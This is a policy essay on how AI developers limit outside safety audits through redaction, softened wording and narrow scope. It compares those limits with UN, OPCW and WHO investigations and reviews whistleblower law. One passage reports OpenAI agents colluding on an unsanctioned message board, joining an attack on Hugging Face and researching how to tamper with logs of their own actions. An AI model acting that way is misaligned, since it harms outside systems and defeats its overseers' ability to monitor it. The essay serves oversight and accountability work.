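METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published it on 5 November. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's account in thezvi. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the full report of about 100 pages. METR could disclose what level of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether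 the findings depended on the redacted material.

OpenAI's latest agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, date from 16 November. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, are the most detailed. A team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may also need an attestation from OpenAI before publishing what employees said. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

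| Evaluation | Access | What the developer could redact | Could evaluators disclose redactions? | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI on each other, August 2025 | Public models, with some safeguards relaxed | No right known | No redactions known | Nothing known |
| METR on four developers, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, private information | Non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR did so only for those it judged highly relevant | Some supporting details, and any company that withdrew |
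| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | METR disclosed the approval requirement | Unknown |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Yes, in agreed wording | Many raw excerpts and some figures |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Three weeks, with internal code, documents and some staff | Sensitive information | Not independently | The detail in a 61-page report |
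| METR on research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, with internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and their effect on the conclusions | No report yet |
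| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks, with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear | Unclear | Results about internal-only models |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | One large training run (METR), the internal workings of models (Goodfire) | Unclear | Unclear | No report yet |

### Conclusions without their evidence

METR's November report on Anthropic is the clearest case of a conclusion published without most of its support, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, as Infobae's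 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The evidence left after redaction was uneven. METR could publish an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers could compare that with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added data from newer, unreleased models. METR could even reveal that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

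METR also published the results of informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It regarded these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers could see the polls but not the data that METR trusted more, so they have to guess what Anthropic removed. A sceptic could easily discredit the polls and believe that METR's case had failed, whereas thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make.

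The redactions matter most for judging future progress. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outside experts can't examine what changed METR's mind or judge whether the changes were justified.

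METR tried to show readers where the report had gaps. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of the report, mentions a table of important evidence that sets out what METR could and could not discuss. METR added that it could hardly describe some redactions clearly without revealing what it had to hide. Its redaction notice is still much better than those in most reports. Readers can see how far a conclusion depends on missing evidence, though they can't judge that evidence themselves.

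Suppose that conclusions like METR's are right 80 per cent of the time and that outside experts, if they could see the evidence, would catch three-quarters of the wrong ones and, for simplicity, never object to a right one. A conclusion that survived their scrutiny would deserve about 94 per cent confidence. If nobody outside can see the evidence, readers have to stay at 80 per cent, however good the evidence is. METR accepted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Infobae reports that METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the data, so other experts' readings would have been especially useful.

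Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster, also said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of those conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence that METR read the data correctly, since he also had access to it. But it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a conclusion that was purely bad for business. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. News that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors as well as worry regulators.

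The October summary on OpenAI's monitoring gave readers less information. They learned that the evaluators had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Security is a good reason to withhold the technical details, but it does not explain why the evaluators could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted their summary. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know that a great deal is missing, while readers of the OpenAI summary can't tell how much, if anything, the company cut.

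OpenAI replied that the "findings helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system" and would shape its later work with outside evaluators. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood said they had not meant the pilot to make the monitoring fully transparent to the public. They told readers to expect more transparency in future evaluations. If the exercise was mainly a service to OpenAI's engineers, a private report was reasonable, but other developers deciding whether to rely on OpenAI's monitoring would still learn very little from the summary.

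Anthropic had tried a different arrangement a year earlier. It wrote its own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, redacted the public version, and let METR review both the argument and the redactions. In its October 2025 review, METR judged that the redactions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given, and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers still could not see the missing text, but they had an outside opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

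### Conclusions in softer words

Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but not where wording has been softened. Most of what outsiders know about softening comes from METR, which has been unusually open about it.

METR wrote in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that it depends on strong working relationships with companies. The researchers were also aware that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" while the researchers drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and in response the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but stood by their substantive claims.

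Outsiders cannot measure the effect of redaction because the earlier drafts are private. The published conclusions are still unfavorable to OpenAI. The researchers reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They also reported that about 700 of these agents joined the attack, and that agents did extensive research on how to tamper with records of their own actions.

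The researchers lost some of their best illustrations, though. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. This seems a tolerable compromise for the main conclusions, but it is worse for anyone who wants to judge the agents' motives, because a paraphrase includes the researchers' interpretation of what an agent meant.

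METR was even more candid about its May report, acknowledging that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It had also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and had contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. Companies had removed interesting details that supported the report's key claims, and METR had not always marked where. The companies' comments on the draft led only to minor edits, for accuracy or to add information.

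Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons hurts readers more, because anyone choosing between two developers needs them. In the joint body, Developer B might have to decide whether to let agents from A or from C work on its systems. A report that describes the average state of monitoring across all four developers would not help B much, even if it were entirely accurate.

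Softening affects what readers can conclude from mild wording more than from harsh wording. Suppose half of a team's findings are serious and half are minor. The team describes every minor finding mildly, but also softens half of the serious ones. A reader who sees harsh wording can be sure the problem is serious, and one who sees mild wording should think there is a one in three chance that it is. By the same reasoning, METR's admissions give readers little reason to doubt its severe conclusions, but some reason to doubt that a mild passage describes a minor problem.

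A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* independent, because OpenAI could redact what it disliked and decline to invite the evaluators again. The commenter still praised the researchers' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. "Independent" is a generous word for a report produced on these terms, but readers would be wrong to dismiss a report that contains so much that embarrasses OpenAI.

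Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account of the incident on the same day as the evaluators' 91-page report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR's and Redwood's work as a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's analysis. The evaluators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work, so their participation is not an endorsement of it.

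### Findings that never appeared

Readers cannot tell from published reports how often a developer has kept a conclusion from being published, because withholding an unfavourable report leaves the others unchanged. The best indirect evidence is how much criticism developers have allowed to be published.

Anthropic has let METR contradict it in public at least twice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. On 5 November, METR published a review of the same part of the August report, after reading both the public and private versions. KSL quotes METR as writing that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

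A company that routinely suppressed unfavourable findings would probably have stopped both. A company could still have suppressed something worse, since it has the most reason to block the most damaging findings.

METR's redaction statements give some further assurance. METR stated in its reports on the four developers and on Hugging Face that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. If a company had forced METR to drop a central finding, that statement would at best be misleading. A reader who trusts METR can therefore mostly rule out suppression inside those two reports. The October summary gives no such assurance, and statements in published reports do not cover reports that were never published.

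The May pilot also let any participant withdraw silently, for any reason, before it had approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't know whether a fifth left. Suppose that ten developers join such a pilot, two get alarming results, and one of those two withdraws. Readers then see one alarming result among nine developers, or 11 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. This could happen even if everything written about the remaining nine were accurate and METR had softened or redacted nothing. METR explained that its reliance on good relationships with companies had influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and acknowledged that the arrangement did not provide robust accountability. A joint body could avoid the problem by publishing the list of participants at the start.

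A developer can also prevent a finding by keeping a question out of the audit. OpenAI set the dates the Hugging Face investigation covered, and the researchers had seven specific questions to answer. Earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope. The researchers could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. However, OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited the team back twice and provided more data after the team pointed out gaps.

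OpenAI's November agreements are also limited mainly by their scope. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on the scope. Goodfire will study models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

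Transluce's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to suppression agreed in advance. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and it has access to some unreleased models, but it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. If it finds that the tests work well on released models but fail on an internal one, readers may learn only the favourable result. They do at least know about the rule, so they can avoid treating a lack of results about internal models as good news.

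The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October consider the agreements a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope, and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment. The three know more about OpenAI than most critics, but they are also in a dispute with it. They describe what OpenAI could hide under these terms and do not identify a finding that it has suppressed.

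OpenAI defended its protocols as a balance between deep access, security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and said it had developed them with input from the assessors. It also said public reports from independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It described the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

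These agreements do not appear to have produced any public findings yet. On 23 November, the newest entries in METR's list of publications were from 5 November. If the work began when OpenAI signed the agreements, Transluce's six weeks will end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Apollo's reports may then provide evidence that earlier reports could not. If OpenAI declines to attest to what its employees told Apollo, and Apollo discloses the refusal, readers will know that Apollo wanted to publish something but could not.

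## What happened when officials or states held back a team's findings

Disputes over a team's draft are better documented in three international investigations than in AI audits. In each investigation, people who had seen the team's work described publicly how officials or states had influenced it, and the other side replied. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they are better evidence of how a team loses control of its findings than of how often it does.

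### Two vetoes over North Korea

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 because of its nuclear and missile programmes. In 2009 it created a panel of experts to help its sanctions committee find violations. The Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel reported twice a year, but the Council could publish a report only by consensus, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Accuses Russia of Covering Up Breaches of N.Korea Sanctions* (2018). Russia could therefore block a report about its own conduct.

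In August 2018, Russia stopped the release of a UN panel's report on North Korea. A diplomatic source told AFP that Russia disputed the report's claim that North Korea had imported more oil than sanctions allowed, according to DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report*. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said only that Russia disagreed with "certain elements of the report", as NK News reported. His British counterpart replied that the panel was independent. Russia may have had a fair factual complaint, since estimates of smuggled oil usually depend on guesses about how full each tanker was. But it also had its own companies to protect, and in the same weeks it blocked an American request to sanction two Russian shipping companies and six of their ships, according to SpaceWar.

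The panel then amended its report. On 13 September the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused it of "caving to Russian pressure" and removing violations that implicated Russians. She said Russia had apparently threatened to stop the report's release unless the panel hid the evidence of those violations. She asked the panel to release the original, and the United States used the consensus rule to block what she called "the tainted report", according to VOA (2018).

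Russia would not accept the original text and the United States would not accept the amended one, so the consensus rule blocked both. If Haley's account is right, Russia's power to block the report also let it change what the report said. Developer A could use a veto in the same way. It could offer to approve ninety pages if the team removed the sentence about the twenty-eight misses, and the team might agree rather than publish nothing.

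The American objection kept a misleading report from being published, but it also left readers with no official report. The United States could object only because the Council's members had seen the original. Haley could say "we know the truth" because she had read both versions, as the Washington Examiner's *Nikki Haley* reported. A joint AI body could protect its members in the same way by sending them the team's first draft before anyone may ask for changes.

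In 2024 Russia used a different veto to end the panel. The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, which required nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (Radio Free Asia, 2024). On 28 March thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia voted against. Weeks earlier the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea, according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024).

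According to the Associated Press (2024), Nebenzia argued that Western countries were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that the sanctions had become irrelevant to restraining its nuclear programme. Russia also said the panel spent its time on trivial matters. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by Japan's Permanent Mission to the UN, five governments, including those of the United States and South Korea, called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigations. Russia's argument is a reason to change the sanctions, but the veto left them in force and removed only the panel that checked whether states obeyed them.

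This veto shows that a good rule for releasing reports does not protect the body that writes them. A joint AI body could adopt reverse consensus for its reports and still let any member close it down by refusing to renew it. If each of the seven members had a 2 per cent chance of refusing in any given year, independently of the others, the body would have only about an even chance of surviving five annual renewals. It would be safer to let the mandate continue until a large majority votes to end it.

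In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the team as voluntary, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, the subject of the panel's last investigations. Its second, in October 2025, covered cyber operations and North Korean IT workers abroad.

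The new team can publish without Russia's consent, but it has lost some authority. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (2025) relies on evidence that its member governments gather and share, so a sceptic can say Russia's opponents wrote the report. North Korea calls the team illegal and unconnected to the UN, according to the Daily Maverick. Members of an AI body who lost a dispute over publication could form a similar group, but they would probably lose access to the laboratory they most wanted to examine.

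### The dissenting inspectors at Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After an alleged chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, it sent a fact-finding mission, which reported to the OPCW's Director-General. On 1 March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It did not say who was responsible because, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explains, its mandate did not include assigning blame.

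That May, a website critical of the OPCW published an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, which the mission's report had not mentioned. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. His view supported Syria and Russia's claim that rebels had staged the attack.

OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said the organisation had left the assessment out because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit, according to SABC News. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the mission's job was to gather facts, and how a cylinder reached a roof is a fact about the site as well as a clue to who put it there.

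Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft, says the final report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than forty deaths (Whelan, 2026). He says it also omitted evidence that certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were at ordinary background levels. In his view, including this evidence would have reversed the report's conclusions.

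The OPCW's defenders, however, say that Whelan's draft was more than 100 pages long and left important questions open, so the OPCW published a 34-page interim report in July 2018 and held back the rest for further analysis. The final report dealt with most of the omitted material, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which strongly criticises the dissenters. The OPCW says that Whelan agreed to the interim report in writing. He left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

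Whelan tried to raise his concerns internally first. By his account, he wrote to Arias in March 2019 to ask for a meeting, which he did not get, and he heard nothing back until June, when Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement. He later learned that Arias's chief of cabinet had told two colleagues, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". In October 2019 he took his documents to a sympathetic panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks published some of them over the following weeks.

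Arias had already opened an inquiry into the leak. His deputy led it with help from two outside investigators, as Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson and Whelan had both seriously broken the secrecy rules. Henderson had hired university professors against instructions, misled them about his authority, and given them a USB drive containing highly protected information. Whelan had discussed confidential material with staff who did not need to know it. The inquiry did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

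The inquiry covered the leak but not whether managers had treated the dissent fairly. Neither man cooperated with it, which weakens their complaint about the result. But the official Whelan accused of ignoring him had opened the inquiry and chosen his own deputy to run it. With that arrangement, anyone who already distrusted the organisation would have been hard to persuade, even if the inquiry was honest.

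The OPCW answered the technical questions much more fully in January 2023. A separate team, whose job was to identify those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. According to the OPCW (2023), this team tested the claim that rebels had staged the attack, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, commissioned test drops of cylinders, and consulted a toxicologist who had never worked on the case. Syria had refused access to the site and said in 2021 that the cylinders had been destroyed, so the team could not examine them again.

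The evidence now clearly favours the OPCW on the substance. The 2023 team was part of the OPCW, but it used outside experts and explained its reasoning at length. All member states could also read the report's redacted paragraphs in a restricted annex.

The OPCW handled the dissent much less well than the science. It could have added a paragraph to its 2019 report saying that one engineer, Henderson, disagreed and explaining why the mission preferred other experts' analysis. Instead, the public learned of the disagreement from leaks, and activists could present Henderson's estimate of probabilities as proof of a hoax. The OPCW took nearly four years to publish its detailed answer.

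Late in 2025 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at international bodies, ruled that the OPCW had denied Whelan due process when it punished him. It awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had first sought, according to Al-Bab. Whelan treats the ruling as a vindication. The judges upheld his complaint about the disciplinary procedure but did not decide whether he was right about Douma.

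### Writing a report with the state under study

China, the state under study, had an even larger role in the search for the origins of COVID-19. In May 2020 member states asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to look for the source of the virus, and WHO and China agreed on terms that July. Seventeen international and seventeen Chinese experts carried out the study, with a leader from each side, and the international team visited Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021. Chinese institutions had done most of the underlying research, which the two sides then reviewed.

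Members of the team soon disagreed about access. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said Chinese law prevented the visitors from copying some data but that both sides had analysed it together in Wuhan. Both accounts could be true, because a visitor can look at a table on someone else's computer without being able to test it properly or show it to a colleague.

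The joint report, published on 30 March 2021, called spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough and had struggled to get raw data. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, also criticised the delays and the lack of access to complete data. China accused its critics of politicising the question.

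Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, said in a Danish documentary that August that his Chinese counterparts had at first opposed any mention of the laboratory hypothesis, then accepted it on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies to pursue it. If his account is accurate, China influenced both the report and what happened after it. As a co-author, Developer A could similarly offer to accept a paragraph about its missed cases if the team dropped a recommendation for further tests.

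Co-authorship also left readers unable to tell whether "extremely unlikely" was the international experts' honest judgment or the mildest wording that both sides would sign. Even people who thought a laboratory accident improbable therefore had reason to give the phrase little weight.

Tedros used his position more openly than Arias had. He published the joint report and criticised it on the same day, so readers had both the experts' conclusion and his objection to it. A chief official who disagrees with a team can likewise publish its report unchanged and object publicly.

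Criticism from him and others did not lead to better access. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan. In June 2025 a new WHO advisory group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested. China says it has shared the information it has.

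A joint AI body should let A's engineers explain logs, correct errors and help run tests, but it should not make them co-authors of the conclusion. A can publish its own interpretation separately, under its own name.

### Where AI audits differ

A disputed AI test is usually easier to repeat than an investigation at Douma or Wuhan. If A keeps the tested version of its monitoring, a second team can stage forty new cases next week. If A claims that its true miss rate is only 50 per cent and that the first team was unlucky, the chance of at least twenty-eight misses in forty cases would be slightly under 1 per cent. The chance of getting at least twenty-eight misses in both sets of forty would be less than one in 10,000.

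A repeat test works only if A keeps the old version and its settings. Syria's lost cylinders suggest that A must preserve what the team tested until any dispute is over. A repeat test can confirm the number of misses, but it cannot settle whether that number justifies the words "cannot reliably tell".

The motives for interference also differ. Syria was accused of killing civilians with a banned weapon, and Russia of secretly breaking sanctions it had voted for. An AI developer with weak monitoring faces embarrassment and lost sales, which many companies survive. An AI audit team may therefore face less pressure. Unlike the UN's experts, though, the team may depend on the company it audits for its next job.

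Russia's veto comes from the UN Charter, and the founders of an AI body could leave such a power out. But the United States or China could still threaten to withdraw, which might work as well as a formal veto. AI developers, unlike these states, must obey national courts, so the law can protect people who audit them in a way it could not protect inspectors in Damascus.

### Minority reports and appeals

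A team member who loses an argument over a finding can ask to publish a dissent with the report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules for inspections, inspectors may attach "differing observations" to their final report. The Douma mission worked under a separate mandate, and its report included no differing observations. Publishing a short statement from Henderson alongside the mission's reply would have harmed the OPCW much less than the leak did.

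In 2022, the first report from WHO's advisory group recommended further study of the laboratory hypothesis. A footnote recorded that three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, disagreed because they saw no new evidence for the hypothesis. Before the 2025 report came out, one member resigned and three others asked WHO to remove their names. The footnote was more useful to readers than the resignation and the name removals because it gave a reason they could assess.

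A right to dissent can make agreement more informative. Suppose 80 per cent of a body's findings are right, and a member dissents from 60 per cent of the wrong findings and 10 per cent of the right ones. If the body suppresses dissents, readers should have 80 per cent confidence in every finding. If it publishes them, readers should have 90 per cent confidence in findings without a dissent and 40 per cent in findings with one.

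Those figures hold only if people dissent because of the evidence. If A's home state put an engineer on the team who objected to every unfavourable finding about A, readers would learn nothing from her dissent, and A could use it to claim that "experts disagree". The body should therefore require dissenters to name the evidence they rely on and to disclose their ties. It should also let the majority reply and apply the same redaction rules to both texts.

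Some team members may be afraid to sign a dissent. The WTO's dispute rules address this by keeping individual panellists' opinions anonymous. Anonymity would protect an evaluator who hopes to work for A again, but it would also hide ties that readers need to know about. The secretariat could perhaps verify the dissenter's identity and publish the ties without the name, although in a team of five A would probably guess who it was.

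A dissent will not help if someone has stopped the whole report. The team could then appeal to the full membership, as some critics of the OPCW tried to arrange. According to the critics' *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, the OPCW's Executive Council voted on 14 March 2019 against a briefing by every member of the Douma mission. One inspector put his case to UN member states in early 2020, at a meeting Russia organised. The United Nations (2020) circulated an account in which he stressed that he was not a whistleblower and that science and engineering should settle the dispute.

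He might well have preferred a less partisan host. If Syria's main ally offers the only platform, an inspector who uses it will look like that ally's witness, whatever his motives. A joint AI body could avoid this by giving any two team members the right to address all seven members in a closed session, with no vote required. Otherwise, a majority that wants to avoid a finding could vote against hearing it.

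The body could make such appeals easier to judge by keeping a signed copy of the team's first draft and a record of every later change and who asked for it. If the draft said "cannot reliably tell" on 3 May and "has room for improvement" on 20 May, the members could see who asked for the softer wording. The record would also protect A, because the members could see when a change had only corrected an error.

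An overruled team could also go to a regulator. If A has told the public that its monitoring works, a finding that the monitoring misses most cases may be evidence of a legal violation. The team's contract should specify, before the work starts, who may lawfully receive the report. A confidentiality clause with no exception for regulators could deter an evaluator from reporting even where a court would refuse to enforce it.

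### Who has legal protection

The last resort is to disclose a finding without permission and rely on whistleblower law. Such laws mostly protect employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct. An outside evaluator who wants to publish an unwelcome finding about lawful conduct often has no protection.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has protected employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. The company may not retaliate against them for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel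 and keep anyone who uses it informed.

If A had publicly made a false claim about how it manages catastrophic risk, its safety engineer could probably use this law to report the twenty-eight misses to the attorney general. A METR researcher with the same logs could not rely on the law, because she is not A's employee. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers involved in managing such risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

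SB 53 also omits outside evaluators from the list of people to whom an employee may safely speak. This matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, which two of the dismissed employees blamed on their contact with evaluators. Other employment laws might help in a particular case, but an engineer at A who wanted SB 53's protection would be safer calling the attorney general than talking to the audit team A had invited in.

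The EU protects more people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach of certain EU laws through work, including self-employed people, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act, so an outside evaluator contracted by A would probably be protected. She could report to a national authority or to the AI Office, which opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025.

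Under the directive, A could not make her sign these rights away. She would not be liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also counts cancelling a services contract early as retaliation. It is much less clear whether the directive would help if A let her contract run out and hired a more agreeable evaluator the next year, which A is probably more likely to do.

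The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Usually the person must first report to an authority and wait up to three months, or six in some cases, for appropriate action. She may go public sooner if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. The directive does not override rules on classified information, so it might not help an inspector whose government had classified the report on A.

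In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give federal protection to AI workers who report certain security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to their employer, regulators or Congress. An evaluator whom A hired directly would probably qualify, but this is less certain for someone employed only by a separate evaluation organisation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with members of both parties, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

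The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including outsiders, from liability under trade-secret law when they confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not stop A from ending the evaluator's contract.

| Law | Who can use it | Who may receive the information | Does it cover outside evaluators? |
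|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through work | The employer, authorities, and the public in limited cases | Probably, if the finding reveals a breach of EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | The employer, regulators, Congress | Probably those the developer hires directly |
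| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | Yes, but only against trade-secret claims |

Inspectors employed by a joint verification body could be worse off than any of these people. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so Whelan went to a special tribunal, where by his account the case took six years. If governments created an AI body with the same immunity, its inspectors might be unable to use Californian or European law against their employer. The founding agreement would have to protect them by listing whom they may tell when someone blocks a finding and by sending retaliation complaints to judges whom the chief official does not appoint.

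## Whether sensitive detail can be withheld without hiding the finding

An audit team does not need a whistleblower law to publish a finding that contains no secrets. If the team can state its conclusion about Developer A without revealing anything dangerous or valuable, A loses its best reason for blocking the report.

The team can test this by showing the proposed public sentence to two people who have read the full report. One has a decision to make, such as whether to let A's agents work on her systems, and considers whether she would decide differently on the public sentence alone than she would on the full report. The other plays an attacker or a competitor and considers whether the sentence would let him do anything new. If her decision stays the same and he gains nothing, the team can withhold the sensitive detail without hiding the finding.

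| What the full report contains | What a public sentence can still say | When the rest can come out |
|---|---|---|
| A method for causing harm | "The model gave untrained testers substantial help with a dangerous task in biology" | Possibly never |
| An unrepaired security flaw | "A's monitoring missed twenty-eight of forty staged cases" | After the repair or on a fixed date |
| A trade secret | "A's monitoring, which uses a method of A's own, missed twenty-eight of forty staged cases" | When the secret has lost its value |
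| A conclusion about risk | "A cannot reliably tell when its agents leave their permitted area" | At once |

The method for causing harm is easier to leave out than it looks, because hardly anyone needs it to decide whether the model is safe to release. The details of the security flaw are harder to separate from the finding, because even the miss rate gives an attacker a reason to try A, so the sentence does not quite pass the second half of the test. The conclusion about risk cannot be split into a finding and a sensitive detail, so if the body withholds the conclusion, it withholds the finding.

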